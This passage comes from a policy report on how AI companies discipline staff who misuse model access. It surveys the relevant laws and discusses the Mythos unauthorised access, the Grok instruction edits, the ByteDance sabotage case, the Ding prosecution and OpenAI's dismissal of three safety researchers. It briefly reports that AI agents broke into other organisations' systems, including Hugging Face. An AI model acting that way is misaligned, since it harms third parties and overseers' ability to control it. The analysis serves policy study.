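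The stored transcripts let Anthropic work out what had happened once it had a reason to look. Similarly, a log that nobody reads can provide proof for a penalty after a colleague or victim complains. It may also deter people for a while if they believe somebody is reading it. That belief would be hard to maintain at an AI company, where some of the staff build the monitors. Anthropic has also publicly acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover all employees and can be switched off in simple ways.

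Anthropic's policy describes a planned improvement, an "eyes on everything" state in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by human insiders. This would come close to what Just Security recommends, with the addition of AI review. Anthropic intends to reach this state before AI can automate the company's research, but treats it as a public goal rather than a firm commitment. thezvi judges that the company is not close to completing the set of measures that includes this plan.

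### Penalties for staff

Anthropic's general promise about discipline is to promptly investigate any reported breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy and, if the report is true, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

"Proportional" suggests that worse breaches bring heavier consequences, but Anthropic's promise doesn't set out a scale of penalties. An FBI employee can look up the penalty for a second finding of negligence, whereas an Anthropic employee can't tell from this sentence whether to expect a warning or dismissal. "Corrective action" might not even mean punishment, since the company could correct a breach by repairing a system. The promise also covers only breaches of that policy, which mostly sets duties for the company, such as publishing risk reports. A researcher who used a helpful-only model to attack a landlord's website might break an ordinary staff rule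 without breaching the policy.

The procedure for handling reports is more specific than the penalty. Staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients, and they can take complaints about the executive in charge of the policy to a board member. Anthropic documents each report and its findings, and the board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports. If the same procedure applied to misuse of access, it would give Anthropic a central record of violations, which the Social Security Administration lacked.

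Other developers' safety policies also focus on systems. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It identifies nine common elements, none of which is staff discipline. Every policy except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers the security of model weights. All twelve cover accountability, by which METR means oversight of whether the company carries out its own policy.

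The frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon base their safeguards on what a model can do, not on how employees behave. OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development for any model that reaches its "High" level of capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This affects internal use because the company can't wait until launch to protect such a model. Google DeepMind sets thresholds for misuse, for AI that speeds up machine-learning research, and for misaligned models. At Amazon, the development team must apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold.

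METR's comparison dates from December 2025, and at least Anthropic has rewritten its policy since. None of these companies is known to have published a scale of penalties for misusing model access. They could still have one, because employers normally put disciplinary rules in a code of conduct or staff handbook rather than a safety framework. Only the people a scale applies to need to know it, so one in an internal handbook at OpenAI or Google could deter staff as well as the Social Security table does, although outsiders couldn't check whether managers follow it.

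### Who has to obey the new laws

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for internal use | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework; give the state confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Plan for risks from internal use and report on them | Developer |
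| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Plan for risks from internal use and report on them | Developers that sign |
| US export controls | In force | Get a licence before giving certain foreign employees controlled technology | Mainly the employer |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers' frameworks and practices | Developer |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | The government would have to approve an advanced model before its release | Developer |
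| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies, which would be liable for some harm | Developer |

Almost all of these duties fall on the company. A developer that breaks the commitments in its SB 53 framework can face monetary penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The maximum is $1 million per violation. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only against companies, not their staff.

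The EU Code has the most extensive staffing commitments. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to defend against insider threats and to run background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights. An Illinois bill, *SB3444*, also covers how developers protect unreleased weights from people inside the company.

SB 53 could make a scale of staff penalties more credible if a company chose to publish one. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" their safety frameworks, as quoted by METR. A company that put its penalties in its framework would therefore risk a fine if it didn't apply them to a valued engineer. Arlen and Kraakman thought this kind of pressure would make an employer's threats believable. The same risk gives a cautious company a reason to keep its penalties out of the framework. No company can use its penalty scale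 to punish protected whistleblowing.

The laws are much less likely to affect petty misuse, because they focus on catastrophes. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers risks from a developer's own "use" or "storage" of a model, as well as from its release. But it counts only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures. Both give companies a strong reason to guard weights and dangerous capabilities, but hardly any reason to pursue an engineer who uses an unreleased model for a side business.

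Duties on companies also depend on the companies reporting themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain why. A company unsure whether it must report an incident caused by its model may be just as unsure about one caused by an employee.

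### Laws that reach the employee

Older laws can apply to individuals. An engineer who copies model weights for a competitor could be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets. It is harder to prosecute someone who merely misuses access they already have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database and the law did not cover his improper motive. By the same reasoning, a researcher with permission to use a helpful-only model probably wouldn't break that law by using it for a private purpose, although what they did with the output might be another crime.

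Congress addressed this gap for tax records by making unauthorized viewing itself a crime. None of the rules and bills in the table does the same for frontier models.

Export controls come closest to regulating an individual's access. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the employer may need a licence first. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this rule to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Just Security, Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees along with everyone else, whether or not those employees had done anything wrong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. An individual who wilfully breaches export law can also go to prison, but the offence is transferring technology without a licence, not misusing a model.

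Companies in other industries manage this risk with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements for such a plan (management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation), but discipline isn't one of them either.

The Just Security article recommends that AI companies adopt these plans, but employment law can hinder the screening. In California, an employer that uses an outside firm's background report must tell the candidate about the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. A witness told the Senate that this can keep companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want the candidate to see the result. The article suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and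 give the company only a recommendation.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the July text, licensed outside bodies would review how the largest developers monitor risk, as well as their "governance policies and practices". That phrase doesn't require assessors to ask how a company disciplines staff who misuse models, though they might reasonably do so.

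Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) lists three main federal proposals as of early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. None has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act's main check comes before a model's release, so it might do little about a model that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see how staff use such models, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

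The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would cover a model that attacked a stranger's website without being told to, but would less clearly cover an attack that an employee deliberately told the model to carry out. If the Act didn't cover the employee's attack, the company might also escape liability under the ordinary American rule that Arlen and Kraakman describe, if the employee was pursuing a private grudge.

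### Reports on insiders

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single kind of risk report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. Whenever a company began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write a new report arguing that this use was safe. The company would share evidence about insiders, including recorded violations, mainly with regulators and in confidence.

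Keeping the report confidential makes it easier for a company to be frank and avoids showing would-be thieves where its defences are weak. But it also means employees can't learn from it that the company caught and punished someone. Any deterrent effect would have to come through the regulator, which might press a company to act if it reported many violations and few consequences.

The reports could also give outsiders evidence they now lack. If every developer reported the number of staff with each kind of access, the violations it found and the penalty for each, a regulator could see whether people reoffended after a warning and whether companies with published penalty scales had fewer repeat cases. The Associated Press couldn't determine this for police because agencies kept inconsistent records. AI companies have far fewer staff with privileged access and could agree on a common format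 before cases accumulate. A regulator could then publish combined totals without identifying any employee or company.

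## Insider incidents at AI companies

Until AI companies report figures on insider incidents, outsiders can learn about these incidents only from news reports, company statements and court papers. Four cases have become widely known, at Anthropic, xAI, ByteDance and Google. Only the Anthropic case involved an unreleased model, but all four show how AI companies respond when someone abuses authorised access.

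### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. The same day, a handful of people in a private online chat group began using it without permission. They relied on the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and on leaked information about the company's practices. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contractor evaluates Anthropic's models. The worker presumably had some legitimate access, though it is unclear whether that access was meant to include Mythos.

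The group collects information about unreleased models and reportedly said it acted out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group's members used Mythos for harmless tasks. In that respect they were more like hospital staff who open a celebrity's record than like thieves. But Anthropic had restricted the model because it could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) points out that good intentions are an unreliable safeguard for such a tool.

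The public learned of the access two weeks later from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The report relied on an anonymous source who feared reprisal, and the group gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had spread further. It didn't say whether it had already known about the access, but presumably it hadn't, because the group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report.

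In late April, Anthropic had still not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had revoked their access, according to VKTR, a technology news site. It isn't publicly known what happened to the contractor's employee. Anthropic announced security changes in August in response to separate incidents in which its models, rather than people, had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic couldn't dismiss, suspend or demote someone who worked for a contractor. It could only close the person's account, keep them off future projects, or sue. Any other sanction was up to the contractor, whose rules may be stricter or laxer than Anthropic's. The other members of the group may not have worked for either company, in which case they could face only legal penalties. They might be easier to prosecute than the contractor's employee, because they apparently had no right to use the system at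 all, unlike the police sergeant in *Van Buren*.

Anthropic has power over the firms it deals with. According to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, Anthropic revoked a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos after the Trump administration became concerned about that company. A contractor that could lose its access, and perhaps its contract, has a strong reason to vet and discipline its staff, but also a reason to keep quiet about any misuse it discovers. Arlen and Kraakman identified this problem with corporate liability. Anthropic could reduce it by treating contractors who report misuse promptly more leniently than those who hide it.

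Even a very effective threat of sanctions might not have prevented the leak. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one would share it would be about 95%. If the threat of sanctions halved each person's chance, the chance of a leak would still be about 78%. When one leak is enough to do the damage, giving fewer people access may help more than threatening sanctions.

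Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar problem in January 2024, when one of its models appeared online without its permission. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. That leak was worse in one respect, because the employee had released the model's weights, which Mistral could not get back by closing an account.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

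At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the misuse involved the standing instructions that control how its chatbot, Grok, behaves. An employee who can edit them can alter Grok's answers to millions of people without changing the model's weights.

In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed the change. Babuschkin mildly rebuked the employee in public, saying the person had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, but he announced no penalty.

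The second change was harder to excuse as a well-meant mistake. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's instructions again, and it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that the change had violated its internal policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

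These measures are almost entirely institutional controls. They should work whether the next person is careless or malicious, and publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for suspicious changes. But xAI didn't name the person or mention any penalty in its statement. It may have disciplined someone privately, and colleagues could still have learned from that.

xAI responded to the first change by reversing and explaining it, and three months later somebody made another. This is some reason not to rely on mild responses alone. However, there is no public evidence that the same person made both changes, so the incidents may be better evidence of a weak review process than of how employees respond to a rebuke.

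A review requirement also can't stop a harmful change that the company itself approves. Nobody had to break a rule for Grok to post antisemitic messages in July 2025, which xAI blamed on an update to its own code.

### ByteDance's intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, treated one intern much more severely. In October 2024, it announced that it had dismissed the intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. Online rumours put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 processors. ByteDance called those figures greatly exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected.

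The company also told industry associations and the intern's university what had happened. Like the loss of a security clearance, this can hurt a person's prospects with other employers. In November the company sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

An intern is unlikely to have that much money, which is the limit on lawsuits that Polinsky and Shavell pointed out. But paying even part of it may ruin someone, and the publicity may have shown other staff that ByteDance would pursue them after they left.

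The intern still won recognition in AI research after his dismissal. In December 2024, NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, gave a best-paper award to work he had led while at ByteDance. Few police officers or hospital clerks dismissed for misconduct have such a strong credential to show another employer. The threat of dismissal may therefore deter a talented researcher less than the salary at stake would suggest.

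### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was prosecuted after he took details of chips and the software that coordinates them. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres and was allowed to see confidential information about them. None of the charges concerned model weights.

Most of the dates below, up to March 2024, come from the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024).

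| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own AI company in Shanghai |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files |
| 8 December 2023 | Google, having detected the new uploads, questions him; he signs a statement that he has deleted every copy |
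| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way ticket to Beijing |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of his company, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI carries out a search warrant |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicts him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft |
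| 20 August 2026 | The judge overturns the espionage convictions |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him to a year in prison, minus one day |

Google had the kinds of controls that security experts recommend. It logged employees' file transfers, compared where people logged in with where they had scanned their badges, and automatically limited network access for staff travelling in China. Ding still avoided immediate detection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with* (2024), another employee scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. By February 2025, prosecutors had counted more than 1,000 files from the first year of uploads, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to*.

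Google's response on 8 December is the closest thing in these four cases to a mild first step. Google had detected the new uploads within six days. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. Google accepted his signed statement, and the indictment mentions no limit on his access for the next three weeks.

The warning didn't stop Ding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have already signed the statement. In the hospital trial, by contrast, a simple email stopped almost everyone. Ding had more to gain than a curious nurse because his company depended on Google's technology, and less to fear from Google because he was about to leave.

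Google also treated his conduct as a first offence, although its logs held records of a year of earlier uploads. It found them when it searched his network history on 29 December. The hospital in Florida made the same mistake with the clerk it dismissed. If Google had searched three weeks earlier, it would have had good reason to skip the mild step.

Ding's punishment was lighter than the charges had suggested, since trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison per count. He also received two years of supervised release and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The Chinese start-up had offered him about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares, so the restitution equals roughly 13 months of that salary.

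Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The defence asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026).

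Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) quotes a Google executive who thanked the jury after the January verdict for "sending a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences". The message was less clear by September, because the sentence was under a year and came more than four years after the first upload. But the engineer must also have lost his job and reputation, and he spent over two years as a defendant. As with the FBI employees who spent months under investigation, the process may have been a large part of the punishment.

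Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the government also imposed sanctions on his Shanghai company, a Chinese investment firm that had backed it and three related entities. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. In Becker's terms, the sanctions reduce the gain from theft as well as adding to the penalty, because they make a start-up built on stolen technology harder to fund. They also penalise investors, who might become more careful to check where a founder's technology came from.

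Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so Ding's lawyers challenged Google's controls. They told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors had said in the indictment that access to the secrets was restricted to staff whose jobs required it. The jury convicted Ding, but a similar defence might succeed if an AI company had weaker controls, and that company could then no longer rely on the threat of prosecution.

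### Private misuse of internal models

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that an employee used an unreleased model's outputs, or ran a model without its safeguards, for personal purposes. The Mythos case comes closest, but most of the known users were outsiders, and Anthropic has not confirmed the details.

This could be partly because such misuse is rare. Few people have the access, they earn a lot, and they would risk careers they worked hard for. Companies also tend to encourage staff to experiment with new models, so some private use may not break any rule.

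But the absence of reports is weak evidence, because the public hears of a case only if the company notices it and someone discloses it. Much of a company's monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models, not misbehaving staff. Disclosure was never simply the company's own decision in the four cases above. Bloomberg's source exposed the Mythos access, users spotted Grok's strange replies, prosecutors charged Ding, and ByteDance announced its case two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already circulating. An engineer who quietly asks a helpful-only model to look into a landlord's website may not be exposed in any of these ways.

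Journalists can ask police departments for disciplinary records, as the Associated Press did, but private companies don't have to answer such requests. The new AI laws require reports mainly about catastrophic risks. A company that discovers petty misuse can therefore deal with it privately, and has good commercial reasons to do so.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that misuse is rare, as a rough calculation shows. Minnesota identified misuse by about one in 125 users of its driver records in a single year. If 1,000 people at AI companies had privileged access and misused it at that rate, there would be 16 cases in two years. If each case had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be an 85% chance that nobody outside heard of any. If each had a 20% chance, that figure would drop to 3%, and the lack of reports would be much more reassuring. Nobody knows the real chance, but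 it is probably closer to 1% for petty misuse that harms no customer.

### Were any of the responses graduated?

None of these companies is known to have applied a published scale of penalties. ByteDance dismissed the person involved and then sued. xAI announced new controls but did not mention a penalty, and Anthropic announced an investigation. Google's response became harsher. It first had Ding sign a promise, then suspended his access, and then cooperated with his prosecution. But it escalated because it discovered what he had already been doing, and nothing suggests that he could have looked up the steps in advance.

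The known cases don't show that AI companies reject graduated sanctions. Sabotaging a training run or stealing a thousand files is serious enough to justify dismissal for a first offense, even under a graduated scale. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a warning that works rarely makes the news. The public record therefore contains mostly serious misconduct and warnings that failed. If Ding had deleted the files and stayed at Google, the public would probably never have heard about the statement he signed.

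## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, not of misusing a model, so a scale of penalties for misusing model access would not cover their case. But the case shows what can follow when a company uses its harshest penalty and outsiders know of no milder steps before it.

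### The accusation and the replies

In its first statement, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company's investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

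Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

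On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied the accusations and urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that they also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

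Each of them gave an account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, but had given "no details on what I said or did or when" and had put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Balesni said he was told in an exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as implying that he had leaked company secrets, and denied doing so. Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.

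OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The research leader also strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. METR declined to comment.

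According to reports later that month, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

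A message that deletes itself is like an unlogged query, because nobody can check it afterwards. Both OpenAI and the researchers would struggle to prove whether the deleted messages contained secrets. Plenty of people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them is little evidence of intent. Their use would look worse if OpenAI had told staff to keep records of their contact with outside evaluators, but it isn't clear whether it had.

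### Charge, reply, fault, penalty, appeal

Fair disciplinary procedure means that an employer tells an employee what it thinks they did, listens to the answer, and reaches a decision that someone else can review. American law requires little of this from private companies. In California, as in most states, an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful and no contract requires more. Federal agencies must generally give permanent employees 30 days' written notice of a proposed removal, with specific reasons and time to answer.

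The table compares a typical graduated procedure with what the two sides have made public.

| Step | What it is for | The OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| Written charge | Lets the employee answer a specific allegation | Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Chance to explain | Catches honest mistakes | OpenAI cites a thorough investigation; the researchers describe meetings that announced the result |
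| Level of fault | Separates carelessness from deliberate breach | OpenAI alleges repeated violations but hasn't said publicly how deliberate they were |
| Proportionate step | Fits the penalty to the act | Dismissal for all three |
| Appeal | Lets someone uninvolved check the decision | None known |

Most of what the public knows about the procedure comes from the dismissed researchers. OpenAI may have interviewed them during its investigation, and it may have an internal scale of penalties under which their conduct warranted immediate dismissal. It may also be keeping quiet to protect their privacy or its own secrets. Outsiders can't check any of this, so they can't tell whether the penalty was proportionate.

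Wang's case shows how much depends on the level of fault. If she never opened the inbox after she stopped needing it, the failure was the IT department's and she did nothing wrong. If it stayed open in her mail program and she clicked on a message by accident, she was at most careless. If she looked through the executive's messages out of curiosity, that was snooping, which the Social Security Administration would punish with at least a short suspension. Passing the messages to someone outside would be worse still. "Accessing an executive's email" could describe any of these except the first, and a log of when she opened the inbox might narrow it down.

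The three researchers had different jobs and, by their own accounts, OpenAI gave them different reasons for dismissal. It dismissed all of them at about the same time. That could be fair if each had done something serious enough to be dismissed, but a published scale of sanctions would have required OpenAI to assess each person's conduct against it separately.

OpenAI's claim of repeated violations would normally support a heavier penalty. But several violations may still count as a first offence if nobody warned the employee in between, as with the Social Security staff who snooped for years before anyone caught them. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it had warned any of the three.

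An earlier case at OpenAI shows that a warning doesn't settle a dispute if the employee thinks it was improper. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. According to Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he had already received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that criticised the company's security. He says he later shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information, and that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was being dismissed and not just warned. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

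If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI did escalate its sanctions, but the first was a warning for telling the board about a risk. An appeal might have removed that warning from his record before it counted against him. Without appeals, a graduated procedure can impose a harsher sanction on the basis of an earlier one that was a mistake.

### When trust is gone

OpenAI's case for skipping the milder steps is that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company didn't spell out the argument, but it is reasonable. Details of how a company's infrastructure fits together could help an attacker, and a leak can't be undone. Retraining is useful for people who misunderstood a rule, so it wouldn't help with someone who understood it and decided that another cause mattered more.

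Giving notice can be dangerous too, as it was when UCLA told Huping Zhou that he would lose his job but left his account open. OpenAI was therefore sensible to take Korbak's badge at once, though having a security guard do it was humiliating.

A company can close an account immediately and still take a week to hear the employee's side. The FBI suspends an employee's access while it investigates and keeps the employee on the payroll. Doing the same would cost OpenAI some salary, but the employee would have no more access than a dismissed one. The British code of practice on workplace discipline, published by the conciliation service Acas, allows dismissal for a first offence if the misconduct is serious enough, but calls for a fair procedure even then.

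A loss of trust can justify dismissing someone without trying lesser sanctions first, but it doesn't explain why an employer would withhold the reasons from that person. The employer may be worried that the employee could use a written reason in a lawsuit. Or a detailed charge might itself contain sensitive information, though these employees had presumably seen it already. Balesni's explanation is that OpenAI had no good reason to give. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and predicted that the company would never give him specific concerns in writing.

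Trust is also a harder standard for other staff to follow than a written rule, such as a ban on sending architecture diagrams to outsiders, because they can't look up how many conversations with an evaluator will make a manager uneasy.

### Colleagues who stay silent

In their letter, the researchers warned that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

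This is weak evidence of over-deterrence. The three had an obvious interest in the claim, no longer worked at OpenAI, and were describing other people's feelings after about a week. Most of the evidence that FBI staff were avoiding legitimate searches was also second-hand. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation, and dismissals for real leaks would mainly frighten people who were considering leaking.

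Still, the fear would be rational for someone who believed Korbak's account. Suppose an engineer would lose $500,000 if dismissed, as in the earlier example, and thinks each extra message to an evaluator adds a one in 1,000 chance of dismissal. Each message then has an expected cost of $500. The engineer gets almost nothing in return, because the benefit of a better investigation goes to the company and the public. The engineer would be safer answering the evaluator's questions briefly and volunteering nothing.

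That would weaken one of the main institutional controls on AI companies. Outside evaluators depend on insiders to explain what the records mean and where to find the important ones, especially when time is short. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days for the Hugging Face investigation, and Nolan notes that critics considered both the time and the access too limited. If the next technical contact is more guarded than Korbak was, evaluators will learn less in six days. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing it.

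Silence inside the company could be just as harmful. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. The warnings didn't prevent the incident, but if employees are afraid to give them, the company loses the chance to act.

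A written charge would have reduced this risk even if OpenAI had kept it private. Korbak could have told colleagues which act broke the rules, or OpenAI could have told them without naming anyone. Staff who learn that the problem was an unapproved file can keep talking to METR, but those who hear only rumours may avoid anything that resembles what the three were doing.

### What whistleblower law protects

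An employee's legal protection depends largely on whom they told. California's general whistleblower statute forbids employers to retaliate against someone for reporting a suspected breach of the law to a government body or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it.

SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Safety researchers like the three at OpenAI probably qualify for this protection, but many engineers with access to the same models would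 not.

Federal whistleblower protections are less complete. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but neither was written for an employee who thinks a model is dangerous. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't by itself stop their employer from dismissing them. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about AI security flaws and dangers.

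None of these covers a report to a private safety organisation or a journalist. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote about the dismissals in a post that Nolan quotes. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosure to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. A legislature would have reason to hesitate, because if staff could send confidential material to any group that called itself a safety organisation, a spy or a competitor could set one up.

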